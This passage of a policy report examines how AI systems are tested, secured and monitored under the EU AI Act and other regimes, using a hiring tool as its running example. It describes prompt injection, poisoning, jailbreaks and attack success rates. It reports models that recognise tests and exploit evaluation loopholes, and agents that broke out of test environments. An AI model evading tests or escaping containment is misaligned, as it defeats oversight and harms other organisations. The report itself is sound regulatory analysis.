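The risk-management draft was open for public comment in Germany until 11 November 2026, according to *AI Risk Management* (2026) from DIN, the German standards institute. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* lists January 2027 as the publication date for the cybersecurity standard. The drafts closest to Principle 1.4, those for the robustness and accuracy standards, are the furthest behind. DIN has a page titled *AI trustworthiness framework* for each, and both pages give a start date of 4 August 2026, two days after the high-risk rules were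 originally due to apply.

The drafting committee missed its earlier deadlines and told member states in September 2025 that it was working towards August 2026. It attributed the delay to technical complexity, the time needed for consensus, and the many experts who had never drafted a standard, according to the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025). CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*, which reports on a session where the Commission pressed for faster work, calls the standards "long-overdue".

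CEN and CENELEC decided to save time by skipping the final formal vote on delayed drafts that do well in their public enquiry. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes the measure as exceptional and temporary. Comments from the enquiry then have to wait for the next edition, so a first edition can appear with faults that reviewers have already pointed out.

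Even with this shortcut, the quality management standard took about a year to go from the start of its enquiry to citation. At that pace, a robustness standard would need to start its enquiry around the end of 2026 to take effect by December 2027, and the committee only started work on it in August. Vendors of hiring tools should probably plan to test for robustness without a harmonised standard.

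International standards fill part of the gap. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authority, lists a published ISO/IEC series on assessing the robustness of neural networks and a second series, still in development in July 2026, on testing AI. It also lists ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for AI management systems that companies can already be certified against. A 42001 certificate shows how a company manages its AI work, but little about whether a particular product passed its tests. Following an international standard brings no presumption of conformity unless the EU adopts and cites that standard.

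### Normal and adverse conditions

Providers may test at any point in development, but Article 9 requires them to test before the system goes on the market or into service. The tests must show that the system performs consistently for its intended purpose. Under Article 15, it must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise from its interaction with people and other systems. It must also withstand outsiders who try to alter its behaviour. A provider might test the hiring tool on ordinary CVs first, then on CVs with missing dates, unusual layouts or foreign qualifications, and finally on CVs written to deceive it.

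Some faults appear only in a real workplace. The AI Act lets providers of AI for hiring and other listed uses test their systems in real-world conditions before sale, alone or with a prospective deployer. The 2026 amendment, in the text published by the Future of Life Institute, extends this option to AI in many regulated products. Member states may also allow trials of AI in cars, trains and aircraft, under a plan agreed between the provider and the authority.

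Under NIST's framework, organisations should measure performance in conditions similar to deployment and show that a system can fail safely when it operates beyond the limits of its knowledge. AI Verify offers a more concrete method because it includes testing software, which can, for example, blur or otherwise degrade the images a model receives and measure how far its accuracy drops. A companion tool, Project Moonshot, tests language models and supports red-teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to make a system misbehave. The AI Act requires such adversarial testing for general-purpose models with systemic risk. The EU code adds that evaluators must make a serious effort to draw out everything a model can do, since a weak test could make a capable model look harmless.

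### Records and the decision to release

A test record should let someone else repeat the test. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that prompt formats, model settings and the surrounding software all affect an AI system's results, so the record should include them along with the scores. An AI system may also fail a test because the task is ambiguous or the test software is broken. A record that omits these details cannot help an authority decide whether a score, good or poor, reflects the system or the test.

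The EU requires providers of high-risk systems to keep technical documentation, and the draft risk-management standard adds a test plan, test reports and a risk management file. For each model, signatories of the code of practice send the AI Office a report explaining why they consider its risks acceptable. Canadian departments publish the results of their impact assessments.

Article 9 allows a release only if someone has judged the remaining risk "acceptable", both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. For most systems, the provider makes that judgement. NIST likewise leaves it to the organisation to decide whether development or deployment should go ahead.

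Canada has the clearest rules on who approves a system. A Level I system, with little or no impact on people, needs no outside review. At Levels II and III, the department must consult at least one qualified expert, for example from a university or another government body. At Level IV, where the effects may be irreversible, it must consult at least two. The department's most senior official must approve a Level III system, and the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, must approve a Level IV system. The weak point is that a questionnaire determines how much scrutiny a system faces, and the department that wants the system fills it in.

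| Rules | Who sets the pass marks | Who decides on release |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The provider, before testing | The provider, with an outside assessor for some systems |
| EU code of practice | The company, through its own risk tiers | The company, with a report to the AI Office |
| NIST framework | The organisation | The organisation |
| Canada's directive | The department | A senior official at Level III, ministers at Level IV |
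| AI Verify | The company | The company |

### Who does the testing

Under the AI Act, the vendor of a hiring tool can assess its own product. Article 43, as published by SpringLex (2024), requires this self-assessment, called internal control, for all the listed uses except biometrics. It doesn't involve a notified body, which is an assessment organisation that a member state has designated. The German engineering association VDE explains that providers of biometric systems can also use internal control if they have applied harmonised standards or the common specifications that the Commission can write as a substitute for them.

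The missing standards can therefore affect who assesses a product. Some product laws let a manufacturer skip outside assessment if it follows harmonised standards. Under the 2026 amendment, a manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI can skip it only if harmonised standards or common specifications cover all of the Act's requirements for such systems, including robustness. Until those standards or specifications exist, a manufacturer that would have assessed its own product has to pay for an outside assessment.

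The amendment also makes the AI Office responsible for pre-market tests of systems under its sole supervision that need third-party assessment. The Commission has to delegate this work to notified bodies, which the provider pays directly. Product safety law has long worked this way. This spares the public the cost but gives the bodies a commercial reason to please providers, although the Commission can withdraw the delegation from a body that does poor work.

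Government institutes concentrate on frontier models. The United Kingdom set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Its American counterpart, part of NIST, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In August 2024, the American institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI giving it access to new models before release, and later that year the two institutes jointly tested a model from each company. Government testers can draw on classified knowledge about weapons that private evaluators rarely have. But the institutes need companies' consent to test models before release, and they have no power to stop a release.

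The EU code requires signatories to bring in independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions. A company is exempt, for example, if it can show that its model is as safe as one already assessed, or if it searches for a qualified evaluator and finds none. Two American companies went further in late 2026 by placing evaluators inside the firm. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, would have access similar to employees'. The company compared them to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors, each with an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact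 confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

An evaluator inside a company can examine models that the public never sees and check whether the published tests match the ones the company ran. But unlike a bank examiner, METR has no legal power, and the companies chose their own evaluators. METR also takes part in both arrangements, which suggests that few people can do this work. A government that wants to make embedded evaluation compulsory would have to find or train more of them.

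### Bills that would require approval

No country described so far requires a frontier developer to get permission before releasing a model. Members of the US Congress have proposed to change that. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the news outlet Transformer, describes three major proposals, none of which was law in early December 2026. All three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, establish evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models.

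Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes furthest on release, because it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, as a public counterpart to Anthropic's and OpenAI's voluntary arrangements. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

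The argument for approval is that a company racing its rivals is badly placed to judge whether its own model is ready. But an approval body would have to decide what evidence is enough, and neither the EU's standards committees nor NIST has produced pass marks it could use. It could refuse a model that clearly fails, but its decision on a model that passes every available test would depend on how much those tests prove. Approval at release also comes too late to address risks from the developer's internal use of a model before then, which is a reason to combine approval with on-site evaluators.

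### What a clean result proves

Suppose the vendor runs 300 CVs through its hiring tool and finds no serious errors. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95 percent confidence is the one for which this chance equals 5 percent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. If 300 trials produce no failures, they support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 percent, and 30,000 trials without a failure support a claim that it is below 1 in 10,000. If employers use the tool on a million applications a year, a rate of 1 in 10,000 still means 100 serious errors.

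A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n, so the vendor would need roughly 475 trials, instead of 300, to support the same 1 percent limit. If the vendor fixes the fault, it needs new CVs for the retest, because it has now fitted the tool to the original 300.

The limit also applies only to the group the vendor sampled. If 30 of the 300 CVs come from disabled applicants, finding no errors among them shows only that the failure rate for disabled applicants is below about 10 percent. A tool could treat one disabled applicant in twelve unfairly and still plausibly produce this clean result. An authority that cares about small groups has to ask for enough trials in each of them.

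For AI agents, small failure rates add up. If an agent has a 1 percent chance of failing at each of 20 independent steps, it will fail somewhere in about 18 percent of tasks. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* points out that a high average can also hide occasional failures that make an agent unfit for use. Testers should therefore repeat each task many times and report how often the agent completes all of it.

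All of this assumes that the trials are independent and representative of actual use, and that the system does not change afterwards. A vendor that tests on last year's applicants to a supermarket chain has learned little about applicants to a hospital. Article 15 requires the instructions for use to include an accuracy figure, but that figure is therefore hard to interpret unless the provider also states how many trials it ran, how it chose them and which version it tested. A government could require these details without setting a pass mark.

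### Attackers and models that recognise a test

The 3/n rule applies to inputs drawn at random from normal use, so it doesn't hold when somebody is trying to cause a failure. An attacker looks for the rare input that works and then uses it repeatedly. A chatbot might refuse 30,000 ordinary dangerous requests and still comply with one odd phrasing. Once someone posts that phrasing online, the failure rate measured in the test is no longer a reliable guide to how often the chatbot will fail in use.

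Attackers are more likely to succeed when they can keep trying. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) compiled developers' own figures on prompt injection, an attack that uses specially written inputs to get around a model's safeguards. The success rate had been falling for major models released between April 2024 and July 2025, but attackers with ten tries still succeeded about half the time. If every try had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 7 percent, and an attacker with 50 tries would succeed about 97 percent of the time. Real attackers learn from each attempt and may do better. These models are now more than a year old, so the rates may have changed, but repeated tries would still raise the chance of success. Testers should therefore report how many attempts they made, what access they had and how skilled they were.

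If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, running more trials only measures its behaviour under test more precisely. Thirty thousand clean results would be compatible with frequent failures after release. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. It concluded that reliable testing before release had become harder, and that dangerous capabilities could go undetected. Neither Article 9 nor the NIST framework offers a specific solution, since both grew out of safety practice for products that cannot tell when they are being tested.

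### The gap between tests and use

Even an honest test of a system that nobody attacks can mislead, because the system's effects depend on how people use it. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) argues that conventional evaluation concentrates on the technology and often misses the human and social factors that matter after deployment. For example, a hiring tool may rank CVs accurately in the laboratory, but recruiters under time pressure may read only the top ten. An accuracy test on CVs cannot detect this, because the fault is in how recruiters use the ranking.

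In July 2026, the OECD's AI policy site published *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* (Tiedrich, 2026), written in a personal capacity. Tiedrich traces the gap to inflated test results and to test environments that differ materially from the real world, and sees growing agreement on the need to close it among countries that otherwise regulate AI very differently. These countries may continue to disagree on whether evaluations should be compulsory, even once the methods are mature. Better methods would still give policymakers firmer evidence, help organisations decide where to rely on AI, and possibly make trustworthy systems cheaper to run.

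This division of the problem is sensible because a Japanese guideline and a European regulation could both refer to the same test. It leaves open who pays for the methods and who checks them, and companies that do well on today's benchmarks have little reason to fund harder ones. Schwartz and colleagues call for a new evaluation ecosystem for studying what happens when people use AI, including the longer-term effects. In practice, this means combining large trials with observation of people at work, which costs more than running a benchmark and takes longer than many companies wait between model releases.

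*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* would make evaluation a core part of development rather than a check at the end. Article 9 of the AI Act already moves in this direction by requiring risk management throughout the lifecycle and a new evaluation of risks when data from actual use comes in. Real-world trials under the Act could supply some of the missing evidence before sale. A hiring tool is a good candidate because a retailer can compare its rankings with recruiters' own decisions before relying on them. Realistic tests are riskier with AI agents. Testers can see how an agent will use real tools only if they give it tools that resemble them, and in 2026 several agents broke out of their tests into other organisations' systems. Testers therefore need both a realistic setting and secure containment, and each makes the other harder to achieve.

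## Protecting AI systems against attack, tampering and theft

An attacker can alter an AI system's training data before the first test, copy the finished model from a server, or mislead a working agent months after release. Passwords and software updates stop some of these attacks, but a language model, unlike ordinary software, receives its instructions and the material it works on as the same kind of text, so it may treat a sentence in an applicant's CV as an order from the recruiter. According to the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), AI needs its own security rules because of such differences, which include data poisoning and injected instructions.

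### Which rules are binding

| Rules | Legal force | Who has the duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Binding, from December 2027 for listed uses | Providers of high-risk systems |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Binding now | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary way to meet Article 55 | Companies that signed |
| UK code and European standard EN 304 223 | Voluntary | Developers, operators and those who control data |
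| US agency guidance | Voluntary | Organisations that choose to follow it |

The European standard grew out of the UK code and has the same 13 principles. ETSI, a standards body that works mainly on telecommunications, published it as *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). Most of its provisions use the word "shall", but they bind a company only if a contract or another rule requires the company to follow them. The Estonian standards body's catalogue entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), does not link the standard to any directive or regulation, so following it brings no presumption of compliance with the AI Act. The CEN-CENELEC cybersecurity standard that could bring one is still a draft.

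American guidance has had some influence through the same standard. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre issued joint guidelines on secure AI development in November 2023, and 19 international partners endorsed them. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* names these guidelines as one of the standard's two foundations. ETSI also refers developers to NIST's catalogue of attacks on machine learning for threat analysis, and to CISA's work on software bills of materials (lists of a program's components) for supply chains.

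### Training data

Poisoning means planting or altering training data so that a model learns something its developer did not intend. A poisoned hiring tool might favour any CV that contains a certain phrase, and tests that did not include the phrase would not reveal the problem. In October 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported, based on joint work with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, that poisoning may be easier than researchers had believed.

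Article 15 of the AI Act requires the provider to take measures against the poisoning of training data and pre-trained components, but only "where appropriate". Signatories of the EU code check their training data for signs of tampering. The code lists this check under insider threats, although much training data comes from outsiders on the internet.

The European standard is more specific, requiring developers to document where they obtained public training data. They should record at least the source and the date. These records let a developer check whether a reported poisoning attack reached its own data, but they do not prevent poisoning, which developers tend to discover after training, if at all. Developers must also publish cryptographic hashes of the model components they share. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. It can reveal tampering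 after release, but not a fault already in the model when the developer computed the hash.

### Inputs during use

Some manipulated inputs, such as an image altered so that a classifier misreads it, cause a model to make a mistake. Others contain instructions. In a direct injection, the user types the instructions. In an indirect injection, an attacker hides them in an email, web page or document that the system will read, which can harm someone who has done nothing wrong. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) describes EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that allowed attackers to extract data without any action by the user.

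Article 15 explicitly covers inputs designed to cause mistakes. It also requires resilience against outsiders who exploit vulnerabilities to alter a system's "use, outputs or performance", in the wording published by the European Commission. This requirement is broad enough to include injected instructions, though the article does not mention them. The EU code covers manipulated inputs in its safety commitments, where signatories promise safeguards that withstand attempts to bypass them.

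The European standard requires developers and operators to design systems that withstand attacks and unexpected inputs. A developer that cannot remove a threat must tell the operator, who must tell the users. This duty is especially suited to prompt injection. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that OpenAI has acknowledged the problem may never be fully solved.

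### The model's weights

Anyone who copies a model's weights, its learned parameters, can run the model without paying for its development and can remove its safeguards. The EU code, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, has the most detailed protections. Signatories keep a register of every device and location that stores unreleased weights, encrypt the weights, and limit who can reach them. They review access permissions at least every six months and run background checks on staff who could gain access. They also run models in isolated environments in case a model tries to copy itself to an outside system or sabotage its own training.

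These duties last until the company publishes the weights or securely deletes them. A model is exempt if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. This makes sense for theft, because a thief would gain little. But the exemption removes the whole security commitment, including the check for tampered training data, and a model trained on tampered data can harm its users even if it isn't worth stealing. The exemption will also cover more models as open models improve.

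The other rules on theft are brief. Article 15 lists "confidentiality attacks" as a threat, and the European standard requires developers to give confidential weights "proportionate" protection.

### The tools an agent can use

An attacker who misleads a chatbot gets a bad answer, but if the system can also send emails, run code or make payments, the attacker may gain those powers too. The European standard therefore requires developers and operators to grant an AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems, and to assess the risk of each. A hiring tool, for example, needs to read and rank applications, but not to open payroll records or message outsiders. Limiting permissions is especially valuable because it reduces the damage even when an attack succeeds.

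Article 15 has no specific rule on tools, so a provider has to derive one from the general requirement of resilience. Signatories of the EU code recognise that they should consider the software others may build their models into, as far as they can reasonably foresee it. However, the company that connects a model to an email account or database is often the deployer, and neither Article 15 nor the code gives deployers security duties.

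### Unnamed attackers and unchecked defences

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity but does not specify which attackers a provider must defend against. A provider might reasonably defend its hiring tool against a dishonest applicant but not against an intelligence agency. Defending against the agency would cost far more. Unless someone specifies which attackers count, an authority cannot easily show that a provider did too little.

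The EU code improves on this by requiring each signatory to define a security goal that identifies the attackers it intends to stop. These must include insiders, outsiders who do not work for a state, and any others the signatory expects. State-backed thieves are not on the mandatory list, although they are an obvious threat to the most capable models. The signatory must also describe the goal to the AI Office, which can then dispute a specific choice.

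Outside checks are weaker. The vendor of a hiring tool assesses its own compliance with Article 15. Under the code, companies need independent security reviews only "if internal expertise is inadequate", and a company that lacks expertise may not realise it. The European standard recommends independent testers but does not require them.

The same standard sets the fullest duties for deployers, which it calls system operators. They must test a system before deployment, keep logs, and prepare plans for incidents and recovery. A government could put these provisions into law almost unchanged. A national rule adds very little to Principle 1.4 if it requires appropriate security only from providers, does not define the attacker they must defend against, and requires no outside check.

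### A hiring tool under two security laws

General cybersecurity law fills some of these gaps. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) covers hardware and software products whether or not they contain AI. According to Sorena, a compliance site, the CRA applies to products placed on the market from 11 December 2027. That is nine days after the AI Act's duties for hiring tools begin.

If the vendor sells its hiring tool as software that employers install on their own computers, both the AI Act and the CRA cover it. (A tool offered purely as an online service may fall outside the CRA.) Article 12 of the CRA, in the text on EUR-Lex, removes most of the duplication. The tool counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act if the product and the vendor's processes satisfy the CRA's essential requirements and the vendor's declaration of conformity demonstrates the protection that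 Article 15 requires. One risk assessment can serve both laws, provided it covers AI-specific attacks such as poisoning and any relevant risks to fundamental rights. The vendor then follows the AI Act's assessment procedure.

Accuracy and robustness remain separate from cybersecurity, as the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) points out. Testing a system with a CV that contains hidden instructions is a cybersecurity test, while testing it with a badly scanned CV is a robustness test. The vendor can run both tests together but has to show compliance with different requirements.

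The CRA also requires the vendor to handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, unless the product is expected to be in use for less time, and to notify the authorities of any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting. If a fix requires retraining the model, the vendor will also need to repeat its accuracy and robustness tests.

Some products need two assessment procedures. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) has stricter rules for products it classes as important or critical, such as firewalls. If such a product is also a high-risk AI system, and the AI Act allows the provider to assess it itself, the provider generally has to use the CRA's procedure for cybersecurity and the AI Act's for everything else.

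Neither procedure covers the employer's own network, but a separate directive, NIS2, does so for some employers. According to a Council of the EU text on the CRA, NIS2 requires organisations such as healthcare and cloud providers and public bodies to take "appropriate and proportionate" security measures. A hospital that uses the tool to recruit nurses would therefore have security duties as a deployer, but an employer outside the sectors that NIS2 lists would not.

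### How often attacks succeed

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to mislead agents built on 13 models. Participants controlled one piece of outside material, such as an email or a web page, in 41 scenarios that included office tasks, coding and operating a computer. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5 percent of attempts against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

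These rates could overstate or understate the risk in real use. Participants could see the earlier conversation and knew exactly which action to cause, advantages that real attackers seldom have, so the researchers treat their results as an upper bound for attacks limited to a single turn. However, the concealment condition excluded harm that a user could have noticed. The rate also depends on which attempts are counted. Attacks succeeded in 3.2 percent of all attempts, but in 12.8 percent of the 67,634 that participants submitted for judging after seeing the agent's response. For every model, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that attackers were running out of ideas.

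Attacks succeed much more often when they are stronger or repeated. On a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, a single strong attack worked against Opus 4.5 in 4.7 percent of cases, ten attempts in 33.6 percent and 100 attempts in 63 percent, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If each attempt had been independent, 100 attempts would have succeeded about 99 percent of the time. The lower measured rate suggests that some targets are much harder than others, so a regulator should measure the effect of repeated attempts instead of calculating it from a single-attempt rate.

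Newer models do considerably better. The Decoder reports that on another Gray Swan test, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded in 5.5 percent of cases against Claude Opus 4.8 and in 2.0 percent against its successor, Opus 5. No attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. Anthropic later described Claude Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model to date on an external benchmark for indirect injection. Cross gives OpenAI's October 2026 scores for GPT-6 Sol as 99.99 percent against direct injection but 97.13 percent against indirect injection, so roughly 29 in 1,000 indirect attacks got through. The indirect score is more important for an agent that reads documents from strangers.

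A score of zero successful attacks can also be unreliable. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes how Anthropic commissioned an outside firm to test the automatic safety check in its coding agent, Claude Code. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded. The researcher Johann Rehberger then tried a targeted attack, which succeeded about 60 to 80 percent of the time on a small sample. By the 3/n rule, 720 independent clean runs would put the failure rate below about 0.4 percent. But repeats of the same scenario are not independent, so the 72 clean scenarios support a limit of only about 4 percent, and neither limit applies to an attacker who can invent a new scenario.

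Safeguards meant to stop models from answering dangerous requests have also improved but still have weaknesses. Government testers at AISI found universal jailbreaks, techniques that defeat safeguards across many kinds of harmful request, in every system they tested. Computer Weekly reports that the time AISI's experts needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours over successive generations of models. But protection varies widely between companies, and in February 2026 AISI introduced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Developers therefore cannot rely on a shortage of skilled attackers to protect their safeguards.

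## Monitoring systems in use, and stopping, repairing or withdrawing them

A hiring tool that passed every test before its sale can become unsafe within months, even if nobody attacks it. Applicants may start writing their CVs with a new AI assistant, so the tool has to rank documents unlike any in its tests. Experienced recruiters may leave, and their replacements may accept rankings the old staff would have questioned. The vendor may retrain the tool, or the company that supplies the language model inside it may switch to a newer version. The employer may also use the tool for a new purpose, such as choosing whom to promote.

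Some of these changes are easier to detect than others. Unusual CVs often show up in the input data before anyone notices an error, and the vendor can rerun its old tests on the day of an update. But new recruiters change nothing in the software, so the difference would show only in a record of how people treat the rankings. The vendor may not know about a new use, though the employer does. Monitoring therefore needs information from both companies about the software and the people using it.

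### What the rules require

A monitoring duty has to specify what the system records, who sees the records, what triggers action and how long the records must be kept. The EU has the most detailed rules on recording. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that providers and deployers can recognise risks and substantial modifications. It lists what the logs must contain only for remote biometric identification: when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which inputs produced a match, and who verified the result. Vendors of other high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, decide what to log.

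Most vendors will probably log inputs, outputs and errors. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that this is not enough, because many serious failures come from confusion over who does what and from poor oversight. For example, a log can show that a recruiter accepted a ranking at 10.42 but not whether the recruiter opened any CVs. But a log detailed enough to show this would also let the employer watch its staff very closely.

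The European Commission's *Article 72* requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as the system is in use, and to have a written plan for this post-market monitoring. Much of the data will have to come from deployers, but the article refers only to data that deployers "may" provide, so the provider would be wise to secure access in its sales contracts. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to monitor the system on the basis of the instructions for use. The provider writes those instructions, so it largely determines how well deployers monitor.

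If a deployer has reason to think that a system may present a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authority without undue delay. The article sets no error rate that triggers this duty. The Commission's guidance on monitoring plans could fill this gap, but it is not due until 2 September 2027, three months before the high-risk duties start for hiring tools. Under the original Act, a binding template was due by February 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* reports that the 2026 amendment removed the requirement to rely on a Commission template. This gives companies flexibility, but authorities will have to read plans in many different formats.

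Providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* reproduces the provider's version of this rule. Technical documentation must be kept for ten years, according to the software vendor Flux Point Studios. If an employer keeps logs for only six months and an applicant complains after seven, a full description of the tool could therefore be available, but no record of what it did to the applicant.

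South Korea's law has separate monitoring duties for frontier models and for high-impact uses such as hiring. The developer of a frontier model must manage risks throughout the model's lifecycle and, as Eichen reports, update its risk assessment every quarter. The assessors must be independent of the development, business and marketing teams. The developer must file its safety documentation with the science ministry within three months of determining that the model is covered, and again within a month if it discovers new risks or a modification increases the risks. These fixed deadlines make neglect easy to spot, but very few models are large enough for the duty to apply.

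The ministry's guidelines for high-impact AI describe how information should move between the companies. The developer should build the means of monitoring and ensure that outputs are stored in a form that can be analysed. The company offering the service should use incidents and complaints to update its list of risks, and send feedback to the developer. Both should keep their compliance records for five years. The guidelines describe this exchange more clearly than the EU articles do, but they are not binding. According to the International Trade Administration, the ministry can investigate serious social harm, such as loss of life or human-rights violations, even during the grace period.

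In April 2025, the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued a memorandum to federal agencies that replaced several risk levels with a single high-impact category (ML Strategies, 2025). OMB presumes that screening applicants for federal jobs is high-impact, and a system can qualify whether or not a human oversees the decision. In South Korea, by contrast, genuine human review usually takes a hiring tool out of the country's own high-impact category.

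Agencies must test high-impact systems in use, where feasible, and have people review them periodically. Monitoring must be able to detect unforeseen circumstances and changes to the system, its data or its context, which covers every cause of failure described above. Agencies also reassess a system after a "significant modification", meaning a change that makes earlier evaluations, training or documentation misleading. This definition is practical because it depends on whether the old evidence still holds rather than on how much code the vendor changed.

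| | EU, high-risk systems | South Korea, high-impact AI | US federal agencies, high-impact AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is recorded | Automatic logs, mostly with contents the provider chooses | Stored outputs, complaints and safety measures | Impact assessments and system documentation |
| Who sees it | Provider and deployer | Developer and operator; the ministry on request | The agency and OMB; the public sees an inventory of uses |
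| What triggers action | Suspected risk or non-compliance | Criteria that the developer sets | Adverse effects, or failure to follow the minimum practices |
| How long records last | Logs at least six months | Five years | No period in the minimum practices |

The American rules have wide exceptions. They do not apply to the intelligence agencies, and small, temporary pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. That officer can also waive individual requirements. However, the approach has outlasted a change of president. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces the Biden and Trump memoranda to the same decade of advocacy by civil society, industry and academics.

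### What an alarm catches and misses

None of these rules contains a numerical trigger, so whoever runs the monitoring has to choose one. Suppose the hiring tool makes 1,000 decisions a week and normally gets 2 percent of them wrong. The weekly number of errors will vary by chance around 20. The standard error, which measures how much the weekly rate varies by chance, is

√(0.02 × 0.98 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0044

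or 0.44 percentage points. An alarm set three standard errors above the normal rate sounds at about 3.3 percent, which in practice means 34 or more errors in a week. If nothing is wrong, chance alone will set it off about once every eight years.

This alarm is good at catching sudden, widespread failures. If a faulty update raises the error rate to 5 percent, the alarm has about a 99 percent chance of sounding in the first week. A rise to 3 percent takes much longer to detect because it sets off the alarm in only about one week in four. The tool will typically have made about 40 extra mistakes before the alarm sounds. The employer could pool four weeks of results, which would lower the threshold to about 2.7 percent and catch the same rise roughly nine times in ten, but only after a month.

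Suppose that 30 of the 1,000 weekly applicants are disabled, and that an update raises the error rate for them from 2 to 20 percent. They now face about six errors a week instead of fewer than one. But the overall error rate rises only to about 2.5 percent, so the alarm does not go off in roughly 19 weeks out of 20.

A separate alarm for disabled applicants, set to sound at three errors in a week, would catch the problem in the first week about 96 percent of the time. It would also give a false alarm about once a year. An employer that monitored 20 groups of this size would get a false alarm every two or three weeks, and its staff might stop taking them seriously. The employer also has to know who belongs to which group, which can mean handling sensitive data. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says the 2026 amendment to the AI Act made this somewhat easier by widening the legal basis for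 some processing to detect bias.

Even a separate alarm detects only a change from the normal rate. If the tool has treated disabled applicants unfairly since its first day, the normal rate already includes that unfairness, and the alarm will miss it. Monitoring therefore has to compare each group with the others as well as with its own past.

The calculation also assumes that somebody finds every error, but an employer, for example, rarely learns that an applicant it rejected would have done the job well. If reviewers can check only 100 of the 1,000 decisions, the alarm threshold rises to about 6.2 percent, and even a true error rate of 5 percent triggers the alarm in only about one week in four. The alarm also counts trivial and ruinous mistakes equally. Severe failures need a separate alarm, which a single case may have to be enough to trigger.

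A regulator could require each provider to state its system's normal error rate, the alarm threshold, the number of decisions checked and the smallest group monitored separately. An inspector could then calculate which failures the monitoring plan would miss, so the regulator would not need to set one threshold for every system.

### Stopping a decision, a product or a supplier

When monitoring reveals a problem, someone has to act on it. Putting the override clause of Principle 1.4 into practice involves a human operator who can stop an individual decision, a provider that can correct or recall the product, and a regulator that can order it off the market.

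The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the person in charge can ignore, override or reverse an output, or halt the system in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure. For remote biometric identification, two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions for some law-enforcement and border uses. There is a long record of operators using such a power in self-driving cars. California required companies that tested these cars with a safety driver to report how often the driver or the system ended automated driving, and the companies reported thousands of cases.

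Human intervention is not always the safest choice. The American rules require a fail-safe where practicable, but OMB notes that some safety mechanisms have to act immediately, without waiting for a person's approval. People can still decide in advance when such a mechanism should act and review afterwards whether it acted correctly.

Under the European Commission's *Article 20*, a provider with reason to think that its high-risk system breaks the EU AI Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers. A withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall also covers copies that customers already have. If the system presents a risk, the provider must investigate the causes and inform the authorities.

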